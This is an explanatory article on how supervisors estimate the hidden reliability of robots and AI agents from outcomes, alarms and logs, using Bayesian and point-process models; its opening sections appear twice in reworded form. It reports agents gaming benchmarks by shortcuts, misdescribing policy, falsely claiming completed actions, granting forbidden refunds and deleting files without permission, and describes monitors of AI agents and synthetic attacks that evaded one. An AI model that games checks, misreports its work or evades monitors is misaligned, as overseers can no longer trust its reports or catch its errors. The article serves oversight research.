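# How Human Supervisors Infer Hidden Agent Quality from Observed Outcomes

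## What does a supervisor try to infer about an agent, and from what evidence?

A supervisor of an automated agent, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a program that writes code, tries to infer its hidden quality, meaning its true tendency to succeed or fail at its work. The supervisor can't observe this quality directly and must judge it from a record of finished jobs, breakdowns, warnings and activity logs. Statistical methods can be used to find the best judgement a given record allows. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, measures the judgements people actually make, which often differ. AI policy usually discusses this subject as human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its behaviour creates a risk. Supervisors infer the agent's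 quality from what they see while monitoring, then decide whether to intervene.

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people at a robotics laboratory in Shanghai supervised twelve robots at once. A floor operator moved among the robots, called for a takeover when one was going wrong, and reset the scene afterwards, while a colleague steered the troubled robot by remote control. A predictive model also flagged moments when a robot seemed to need help. The floor operator could not watch all twelve robots at once, and so had to keep judging which ones to leave alone. Suppose one robot drops a part. The cause could be bad luck, a worn gripper, or an inability to handle that part in the control software, which all twelve robots share. If a second robot dropped the same part, that would suggest the software was at fault.

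Two people for twelve robots is a generous ratio compared with that of Waymo's driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. They answer requests from the cars' software and don't continuously watch any car. Many users of coding agents have stopped reading the individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since August an automated check has by default replaced the user's approval of each action in new sessions on individual and team plans, and the company planned the same default for most of its other apps from late October. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses them.

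Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but attentive reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude put to them, so they can push back, though people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. Only tests with planted hazards can show how often reviewers catch unsafe work. Meanwhile, agents can do more damage. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) accordingly treats oversight of many agents as a problem of rationing attention.

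### Three hidden quantities

The simplest thing a supervisor can try to infer is how often the agent fails. This is the agent's hazard rate, the expected number of failures per unit of time, distance or work, such as two per hundred tasks or one per hundred thousand miles.

A pass/fail score does not distinguish a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error from one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The same researchers found a similar problem when they compared two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, on a simulated airline help desk. The models were about equally consistent at completing tasks over repeated attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to let a persistent customer talk it into a credit, refund or upgrade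 that the airline's policy forbade.

A supervisor also wants to know an agent's hazard type, the unobserved class it belongs to, defined by how often or in what way it fails. Types can be quite distinctive. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) sorted the violations of three models on customer-service tasks. They found that 78% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations concerned company policy, which the model either broke or misdescribed to customers. GPT-5's errors were spread more widely across policy, the execution of tasks and the customer's wishes. Someone supervising Kimi would therefore do well to check its statements about policy first, while a supervisor of GPT-5 has no such obvious place to start.

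A supervisor also tries to infer whether the agent has changed since it produced its record. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes reliability as a hidden variable that can shift because the surroundings change, a sensor becomes noisy or someone attacks the system. Bad weather, for instance, can degrade software that helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Gaube and colleagues add model drift, a gradual loss of performance after deployment. They also point out that people in different roles can notice different things. A radiologist correcting one AI-written report sees a single error, whereas a developer who follows results over many patients can see a trend.

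These quantities are hard to distinguish. Five failures in a week, after a quiet month, could come from an agent that was always mediocre but had been lucky, from a sound agent having a bad week, or from a software update on Monday. The remedies differ (replacing the agent, leaving it alone, or undoing the update), but a count of failures may fit all three explanations fairly well.

### Outcomes, alarms and logs

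Whether a job succeeded or failed is the easiest evidence to collect. It is also the most direct evidence about the hazard rate, since a supervisor can count successes and failures and use a statistical model to estimate the rate. But a run marked as a success may have been done incorrectly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe an agent in a biology laboratory that had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them. By chance that fly moved at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and the benchmark marked it correct. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the run.

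Successful outcomes may often conceal breaches of procedure. Cao and colleagues found such breaches in between 27% and 78% of the successes in their customer-service tests, though I would not rely on the exact range. For example, an agent might make a false statement about policy or claim to have done something it had not done.

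## What does a supervisor try to infer about an agent, and from what evidence?

The supervisor of an automated agent, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a program that writes code, tries to infer its hidden quality, meaning its true tendency to succeed or fail at its work. Nobody can observe this tendency directly, so the supervisor has to judge it from a record of finished jobs, breakdowns, warnings and activity logs. Statistical methods can find the best judgement that a given record allows. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, measures the judgements people make in practice, which are often different. AI policy usually treats the subject as part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its behaviour creates a risk. Supervisors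 infer the agent's quality from what they monitor and use that judgement to decide whether to intervene.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics laboratory in Shanghai where two people supervised twelve robots at once. A floor operator moves among the robots and calls for a takeover when one is going wrong. A colleague then steers that robot by remote control, and the floor operator puts the scene back in order afterwards. A predictive model also flags moments when a robot seems to need a takeover. The floor operator cannot watch all twelve robots at once, so they have to keep judging which ones to leave alone. If a robot drops a part, the cause may be bad luck, a worn gripper, or control software that cannot handle that part at all. Because the robots share the software, a second robot dropping the same part would suggest that the software is at fault.

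Some deployed systems have far fewer people per machine than two for every twelve robots. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the driverless-taxi company has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, and that they answer requests from the cars' software without continuously watching any car. Many users of coding agents no longer read each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that since August an automated check has by default replaced the user's approval of each action in new sessions on individual and team plans, and that the company planned the same for most of its apps from late October. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses them.

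Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, but attentive reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they can push back, though people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. Measuring how often reviewers catch unsafe work requires tests with planted hazards. Meanwhile, agents can do more damage than before. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) accordingly treats overseeing many agents as a problem of rationing attention.

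### Three hidden quantities

The simplest thing a supervisor can try to infer is how often the agent fails. The agent's hazard rate is its expected number of failures per unit of time, distance or work, such as two per hundred tasks or one per hundred thousand miles.

A success rate doesn't show what goes wrong when an agent fails. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. Both would get the same pass/fail score. The paper also gives a real example from a simulated airline help desk, where two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, were about equally good at completing tasks consistently over repeated attempts. An airline comparing only those scores would have had no reason to prefer either, but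 GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to let a persistent customer talk it into a credit, refund or upgrade that the airline's policy forbade.

A supervisor also tries to infer an agent's hazard type, the unobserved class it belongs to, defined by how often or in what way it fails. Types can be distinctive. When Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, sorted three models' violations on customer-service tasks, 78% of those by Kimi-K2-Thinking concerned company policy, which the model either broke or misdescribed to customers. GPT-5's errors were spread more widely across policy, task execution and the customer's wishes. A supervisor would do well to check Kimi's handling of policy first, but has no such obvious place to start with GPT-5.

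A supervisor also tries to infer whether the agent has changed since its past performance was observed. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, describe reliability as a hidden variable that can shift because the surroundings change, a sensor becomes noisy or someone attacks the system. For instance, bad weather can degrade software that helps air traffic controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft. Gaube and colleagues add model drift, a loss of performance over time. They distinguish between a radiologist, who sees a single error when correcting one AI-written report, and a developer, who can see a trend by following results over many cases.

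These quantities are hard to tell apart. Five failures in a week, after a quiet month, could come from a mediocre agent that had been lucky until then, a sound agent having a bad week, or a software update on Monday. The remedy is to replace the agent in the first case, leave it alone in the second, and undo the update in the third, but a count of failures alone may fit all three explanations reasonably well.

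### Outcomes, alarms and logs

The easiest evidence to collect is whether the job succeeded or failed. These outcomes also bear most directly on the hazard rate, since a supervisor can count them and use a statistical model to estimate the rate. But a job can be counted as a success even when the agent did it incorrectly. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory where an agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and was counted as correct. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the run.

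This may be common. Cao and colleagues found that between 27% and 78% of the successes in their tests concealed a breach of procedure, such as a false statement about policy or a claim that the agent had done something it had not. The exact range is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 was both the grader and one of the three models tested, though the researchers checked 131 cases by hand.

Failures can also mislead. Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks on their airline benchmark, including database errors and reference answers that contradicted the stated policy. These tasks accounted for much of the agents' apparent unreliability. Without them, the average share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

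An alarm is a signal from a monitoring device or program that something may be wrong. Alarms let a supervisor manage by exception. *Attune* (2026), a study of people who oversee robots remotely, distinguishes this from continuous watching. A false alarm is one raised when there is no hazard, and a miss is a hazard that the monitor fails to flag. The detection rate is the share of real hazards that the monitor catches. When the safety company Apollo Research ran synthetic attacks against Anthropic's automated check, the check missed 7% of them after improvements, a detection rate of 93%. Apollo had designed the attacks to find gaps, so this figure is weak evidence of how the check performs in ordinary use.

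Unlike an outcome, an alarm can come before the harm, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent acted badly. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that a person still has to decide whether the flagged action was a defensible judgement, and in cybersecurity many alerts turn out to be false. The absence of an alarm is also ambiguous. If a driverless car's software misreads a scene without registering any difficulty, it doesn't request help, and the remote assistants see nothing unusual.

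Logs record the steps between the instruction and the result. They are the best evidence about the kind of fault, and the record of the run showed what had happened with the single fly. But logs can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log came to 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain itself instead is unreliable, since such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. A long log may also lack what the supervisor needs. Cao and colleagues note that ordinary logs record which tools an agent used but not whether its statements to the customer matched what it had looked up.

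One option is to have another model read the logs, but the supervisor then needs to know whether that model is reliable. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specified behaviour in a transcript is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That seems right for behaviour such as deleting a branch, but it is less clear for a subtle error of method. They do want people to check a sample of the model's labels.

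Some faults, called silent failures, get past all of this without setting off an alarm or producing a visible error. In the same biology laboratory, agents sometimes passed data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If an agent overlooks the difference, every label is one video frame away from the movement it describes, but the code still runs without errors and the plot looks plausible.

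### Updating on a failure

How far should a single failure move a supervisor's opinion? The answer depends on what the supervisor thought beforehand. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. A sensible prior often comes from the base rate, which is how common the hazard or hazard type is before any evidence about this case. The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule connects them, most simply in the form of odds:

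$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose one agent in ten is faulty, and that a faulty agent fails 10% of its tasks while a sound one fails 2%. The prior odds that a given agent is faulty are 1 to 9. If the agent then fails a task, those odds are multiplied by five, because a faulty agent is five times as likely to fail. The odds become 5 to 9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36%.

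Counting agents gives the same result. Of 1,000 such agents, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. If each does one task, the faulty ones produce 10 failures and the sound ones 18. Ten of the 28 failures, about 36%, come from faulty agents. An agent that has just failed is still more likely to be sound than faulty, because sound agents are much more common. If only one agent in a hundred were faulty, the same failure would raise the probability that the agent is faulty to only about 5%.

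Each success lowers the probability of a fault, but only slightly. A faulty agent succeeds 90% of the time and a sound one 98%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.92, so one success lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 9.3%. It takes about nineteen successes to offset one failure, and twenty successes in a row, with no failures, multiply the odds of a fault by about 0.18, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 2%.

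The same rule applies to alarms and log entries. Suppose faulty agents delete files without permission in one task out of 100, and sound agents do so in one out of 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 100, so one log entry recording such a deletion raises the supervisor's probability that the agent is faulty from 10% to about 92%, far more than an ordinary failure could.

The arithmetic depends on four assumptions: the two failure rates are known, each task is independent of the last, the agent does not change, and its successes are real. Supervisors can rarely count on all four.

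### From estimate to reliance

Bayes' rule gives the probability justified by the record. Perceived reliability is the supervisor's own estimate of how often the agent is right. The experiments that Strickland and colleagues analysed measured it by asking people, after each case, how likely the automation's next answer was to be correct.

Trust is a willingness to rely on the agent, and perceived reliability is only one part of it. In *Trust in automation*, a review that researchers still use for its definitions, Lee and See call trust an attitude. They argue that beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and intention leads to reliance, which is a behaviour. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. For example, an operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Trust can also have a poor basis. *From Trust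 to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes people who highly trust a system merely because it agrees with them.

Experimental evidence supports this distinction. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, with help from an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over the session for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, but the rate at which people switched to the aid's answer when it contradicted their own tended to rise in one group and fall in the other. The effect was modest, and only the difference between the two trends was statistically clear.

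*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed many such studies and found only a weak correlation between how much people say they trust automation and how much they depend on it. When experiments raised the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, the reverse of what Holland and colleagues saw. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor guide to what a supervisor will do or has learned.

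Reliance also depends on the stakes. In a simulator study of 40 drivers, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025, *How Can I Trust You?*) found that drivers trusted the automation less, took over more often and watched the road more closely when the risk was high. The high-risk drive combined heavy rain and a threatened loss of pay with slight swerves by the car, so the drivers may have been responding both to the stakes and to new evidence about the car.

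The two are easy to separate on paper. Suppose an inspection takes one hour and reliably finds a fault if there is one. If leaving a faulty agent alone leads to two hours of rework, inspection is worthwhile only when the probability of a fault exceeds 50%, so the agent that has just failed, at 36%, can carry on. If it leads to forty hours of rework, the threshold drops to 2.5%. Then even a new agent, at 10%, needs inspecting, while one with twenty straight successes, at about 2%, falls just below the threshold.

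## Which statistical models turn outcomes into an estimate of quality?

The calculation that gave an agent a 36% chance of being faulty after one failure used two known failure rates, 2% and 10%. Supervisors more often start with a count, such as three failures in fifty tasks, and must estimate the rate from it. The simplest statistical models for this use only totals. More complex models also use the order of the failures, which matters if an agent's quality can change or one error can cause another.

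### Failures per task

The beta-binomial model suits work that divides into separate tasks, each of which succeeds or fails. Call the agent's failure probability $\theta$. The supervisor describes a prior opinion of $\theta$ with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, $a$ and $b$, act like $a$ failures and $b$ successes seen earlier. After $f$ failures in $n$ tasks, Bayes' rule gives another beta distribution:

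$$\theta \mid f,n \sim \text{Beta}(a+f,\; b+n-f), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a+f}{a+b+n}$$

Suppose similar agents have failed about 5% of the time, and the supervisor gives that experience the weight of 20 tasks, so $a=1$ and $b=19$. If the agent then fails three of fifty tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(4, 66). Its mean, 5.7%, is the probability that the next task fails. The true failure rate has a 95% chance of lying between 1.6% and 12%, so fifty tasks are too few to distinguish an agent that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time. Some researchers use the same updating rule to model human trust.

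The choice of prior matters most when an agent has not yet failed. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on reading the official hazard statements for chemicals from images of web pages. On chemicals with two or more statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. Across a set of priors, the estimated failure rate stayed between 42% and 44% for Qwen but ranged from 0.03% to 2.6% for GPT-5-mini. Conservative Bayesian inference goes further and finds the worst case among all priors that fit a few stated beliefs.

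The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. In this test they weren't, because the 70 runs were ten attempts at each of seven chemicals, and all of Gemini's failures came from one chemical. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted chemicals instead of runs, the top of the range for GPT-5-mini's overall failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

A formula from Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, shows how little repetition can buy. If an agent attempts each of $M$ tasks $N$ times, the variance of its average success rate is

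$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]/N}{M}$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's success probability on a given task and $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ from task to task. In their illustration, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Ten attempts at each of nine tasks give a standard error of 9.6 percentage points. Ninety different tasks would give 5.0. Even endless attempts at the same nine tasks would only bring the error down to 8.7, because nobody would have learned anything about the tasks left out.

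### Failures over time

A robot or a car may have no natural unit of work to count, and its failures come at odd moments over hours or miles. Here the usual choice is the gamma-Poisson model. If the hazard rate is a steady $\lambda$, the number of failures $k$ in a time $t$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda t$. The supervisor's prior for $\lambda$ is a gamma distribution, whose parameters act like $a$ failures seen in $b$ hours, and the update again consists of addition:

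$$\lambda \mid k,t \sim \text{Gamma}(a+k,\; b+t), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a+k}{b+t}$$

If the prior is equivalent to observing two failures in 100 hours, and the robot then fails once in 200 hours, the posterior is equivalent to observing three failures in 300 hours. The best estimate is one failure per 100 hours, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.4 failures.

This remaining uncertainty makes both failure-free periods and periods with many failures more likely. If the failure rate were known to be one per 100 hours, the robot would have a 37% chance of no failures in the next 100 hours and a 1.9% chance of four or more. Under the posterior, those chances are 42% and 3.8%. A supervisor who treats the best estimate as certain will therefore see four or more failures in 100 hours about twice as often as expected.

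The model treats every hour as equally dangerous and failures as independent. A mile through roadworks is more dangerous than a mile on an empty road, so a supervisor should keep separate counts for conditions that differ a lot.

### Good machines and bad machines

Often a supervisor cares less about the exact rate than about whether a machine is of the good or the bad type. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, model this choice for the users of a new technology. Their example is the lithium-ion battery in aircraft: after a series of incidents in which such batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350. In the model, bad machines break down at the Poisson rate $\lambda_1$ and good ones at a lower rate $\lambda_0$, and the users know both rates. Let $p$ be the probability that the machine is bad. While nothing breaks, $p$ drifts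 down, and at each breakdown it jumps up:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\,p(1-p), \qquad p \;\to\; \frac{\lambda_1 p}{\lambda_1 p + \lambda_0(1-p)}$$

After $k$ breakdowns in a time $t$, the two movements combine into

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{k} e^{-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)t}$$

Suppose a bad machine breaks down at a rate of 0.10 a day and a good one at 0.01, and one machine in ten is bad. Thirty days without a breakdown lower the probability that a machine is bad from 10% to 0.7%, and a breakdown on day thirty then raises it to 7%. If the breakdown had come on the first day instead, the probability would have risen to about 50% and then fallen to the same 7% by day thirty, because it depends only on the number of breakdowns and the total time observed. If good machines never fail ($\lambda_0 = 0$), a single breakdown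 proves the machine bad.

Keller and Rady also assume that all machines of a design share one type, so each user learns from everyone else's breakdowns. Twelve robots running the same software collect thirty robot-days of evidence in two and a half days. That evidence is only about the software, because a worn gripper on one robot is not evidence about the other eleven.

The chance to learn whether a machine is good can justify using it even when it is probably bad. Suppose good machines never fail, bad ones fail at a rate of 0.10 a day, each breakdown costs 20, and a safe substitute costs 1 a day. A bad machine then costs 2 a day on average, so a user who considers only today's costs would switch to the substitute once the probability $p$ that the machine is bad passes 50%. But a patient user can retire the machine at its first breakdown, and so risks paying for only one. If that user discounts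 future costs by 1% a day, Keller and Rady's formula puts the switching point at 92%. If breakdowns cannot be undone, the user should set their cost far higher, which lowers the switching point.

### How fast the types separate

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures how much evidence has built up, and each task adds to it or subtracts from it. If the agent is faulty and fails 10% of its tasks, against 2% for a sound one, the average gain per task is

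$$0.10\,\ln\frac{0.10}{0.02} + 0.90\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.98} \approx 0.084$$

A likelihood ratio of 20 has a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching it takes about 36 tasks on average for a faulty agent. The number varies greatly by chance: after 36 tasks, only about half of faulty agents will have failed the four times needed to pass 20. Even a ratio of 20 is not proof, since it raises a prior of 10% to only 69%. If the agent is sound, equally strong evidence in its favour takes about 58 tasks.

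If both rates were ten times lower, at 0.2% and 1%, the supervisor would need about 370 tasks instead of 36. They would still need to see three or four failures, and these would arrive ten times more slowly. Agents with similar failure rates are even harder to tell apart. Distinguishing an agent that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 8% would take nearly 1,200 tasks, even though both fail often. A supervisor who sees a handful of tasks a week can therefore recognise very bad agents but not rank decent ones.

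### When a fleet seems to improve

Suppose 1,000 agents start work on the same day. Half of them fail at a rate of 0.01 a day and half at 0.10, and the operator removes each agent at its first failure. On the first day, the fleet's hazard rate is the average of the two, 0.055. After $t$ days it is

$$h(t) = \frac{0.01\,e^{-0.01t} + 0.10\,e^{-0.10t}}{e^{-0.01t} + e^{-0.10t}}$$

By day 30, about 370 reliable agents but only 25 unreliable ones remain, and the rate has fallen to about 0.016. A manager who sees the fleet's monthly figures might conclude that the agents had learned from experience, although none of them had improved.

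Statisticians call the unobserved difference between agents frailty. Each agent has a hidden multiplier $Z$ on a standard hazard, and the share of agents still running at time $t$ is the average of $e^{-Z H(t)}$ across agents, where $H(t)$ is the standard hazard accumulated up to that time. $Z$ must stay fixed for each agent.

Frailty can also distort a comparison between two fleets. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes an imaginary medical trial in which a treatment halves everyone's death rate, but half the patients carry an unknown gene that makes them five times as likely to die. The ratio of the treated group's death rate to the control group's starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.70 after five units of time, because the treatment has kept more of the vulnerable patients alive. Similarly, a software update that halved every robot's failure rate could look less and less effective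 as the weaker robots dropped out of the fleet without the update.

The hidden multiplier can belong to the task instead of the agent. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) gives each task an unobserved difficulty, which makes different agents' completion times on the same task positively correlated even though the agents work independently. When two agents fail at the same task, a supervisor may therefore learn more about the task than about either agent.

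Task difficulty is central to a dispute about whether AI agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The evaluation organisation METR measures how often agents complete software tasks that take people various lengths of time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned an earlier view that agents face a constant hazard, meaning a constant rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed. The new evidence was Gus Hamilton's analysis using the Weibull curve, $S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$, in which a shape $k$ below 1 means that the hazard falls with time. Every AI model had a $k$ below 1, typically about 0.6.

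*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the conclusion doesn't follow from such curves. METR's long and short tasks are different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, produces the same falling curve, just as the mixed fleet did. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varied difficulty, a Weibull fit returned a shape parameter of 0.53.

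Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations. If an agent's hazard on a task is a constant $Z$ per hour, two successful one-hour runs have probability $e^{-Z}\times e^{-Z} = e^{-2Z}$, the same as one successful two-hour run. This holds for every $Z$, and therefore for any mixture, provided that long tasks have the same spread of $Z$ as short ones. Two one-hour successes are less likely than one two-hour success if the hazard falls as the work goes on, and more likely if it rises.

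Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely on the falling side. When he compared runs made at different times, the intervals for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases lay entirely on the rising side. The newer release was less clear, and when only tasks that METR had timed on real people were included, none of the ten strongest models showed a rise. Even a clear rise might mean that long tasks are disproportionately difficult rather than that agents deteriorate while working. So Ord's inference fails, but the opposite one isn't established either. Settling the question would require runs of the same task cut to several lengths.

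### Quality that changes

The beta-binomial, gamma-Poisson and two-type models all treat an agent's quality as fixed, so the order of its failures doesn't affect their estimates. A hidden Markov model allows quality to change. The agent is in one of several hidden states, each with its own failure rate, and may move to another state between tasks. The probability of each move depends only on the current state.

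With two states, let $p_t$ be the probability that the agent is degraded after task $t$, $d$ the chance that a sound agent degrades before the next task, and $r$ the chance that a degraded one recovers. Before seeing the next outcome, the supervisor should expect the agent to be degraded with probability

$$p^{-}_{t+1} = (1-r)\,p_t + d\,(1-p_t)$$

and then apply Bayes' rule to the outcome as usual.

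Suppose $d$ is 1% and $r$ is 9%, so that an agent spends a tenth of its tasks degraded, in spells averaging eleven tasks. It fails 2% of tasks when sound and 10% when degraded. Suppose also that it fails two of twenty tasks. If the failures were the first two tasks, the probability that the agent is degraded at the end is 9%. If they were the last two, it is 60%. The fixed two-type model, with the same prior of 10%, gives 37% in both cases.

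Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fitted a model of this kind to language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their results suggest that treating successive tasks as independent can make reliability estimates overconfident, much as counting ten attempts at one chemical as ten separate tests did. Ten failures in a single bad spell are weaker evidence about the long-run rate than ten scattered ones. However, the researchers built their sessions from benchmark results, and the fitted states have no physical meaning, so a state with a low success rate could be a muddled conversation or a run of difficult questions.

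The model also needs stable probabilities of moving between states. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) uses a continuous-time version with one normal regime and several degraded ones, and assumes that the system can always get from any regime to any other. This assumption is reasonable for temporary disturbances such as bad weather, but it fits poorly with a faulty software update, which stays until someone removes it. A change-detection method that estimates when the change happened suits that case better.

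If the logs show an agent's intermediate steps, some of the states need not be hidden. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to agents' traces, with success and failure as the two end points. A company with a refund agent could use such a chain to estimate how often the agent would succeed if allowed more steps, which a pass rate alone can't provide.

### Do errors breed errors?

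In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The formula, as given in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017), is

$$\lambda(t) = \nu + \sum_{t_i<t} g(t-t_i)$$

where $\nu$ is a constant background rate, the $t_i$ are the times of past events, and $g$ describes how much each one adds and how quickly its effect fades. Suppose an agent has a background rate of 0.1 errors an hour, and each error adds $0.5e^{-u}$ to the rate after $u$ hours. Just after an isolated error the rate is 0.6, and two hours later it is down to 0.17. Each error directly triggers half an error on average. Those errors trigger others in turn, so the long-run rate is 0.2, double the background rate.

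In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a history helps predict AI agents' errors. Their first source was *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of logs from cloud coding agents on GitHub, nearly all from GitHub's Copilot. They used 163 sessions from five software projects and distinguished wrong actions from false statements about the project. About five minutes into one session, the agent tried to read a script at the wrong address. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code containing that step.

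The other source was ODCV-Bench, which *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) introduced to test whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. Yan and colleagues counted 270 technical failures, such as malformed commands, in 950 runs. They did not count broken rules.

On both sources, they compared a Hawkes-type model with a matched model that ignored past errors, scoring each by the log probability, in nats, that it gave to data not used in fitting.

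| Data and what the model predicts | Held-out data | Gain from history (nats) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, timing of errors | 78 sessions, 52 errors | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs, timing and type | 78 sessions, 52 errors | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, failure at each decision | 950 runs, 9,017 decisions | 4.2 per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A timing gain of 10 nats over 52 errors means that the history model gave each error about 21% more probability on average, after allowing for the errors it predicted that did not occur. The gain is useful but modest, and it comes from few cases, since only eight of the held-out AgentLogs sessions contained more than one error. The labels are provisional, and the researchers had explored the data before choosing this split. On an earlier, smaller test set the timing gain was 1.9 nats, with a 95% interval that included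 zero.

Past errors can help predict future ones even if no error causes another. Suppose half of all sessions are easy, with a 2% chance of failure at every step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The next step then fails 5.8% of the time after a success and 8.7% of the time after a failure, because a session with a failed step is more likely to be a hard one.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that hidden task difficulty can produce clusters, but their comparison does not control for it. The AgentLogs baseline adjusts for the project, the type of model and the age of the session, but not for how hard each session was. The ODCV-Bench results also hint that hidden difficulty plays a part. Adding history improved the score by 12 nats when the researchers fitted the models to all the data, but by 38 nats on held-out data, although extra terms normally help less on new cases. Each held-out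 case paired an AI model with a scenario, and that pairing was absent from the data used to fit the baseline. Plausibly, the baseline often misestimated how hard the pairing would be, and an early failure corrected the estimate. A fairer test would be to give each session its own frailty and then check whether recent errors still improved the forecast.

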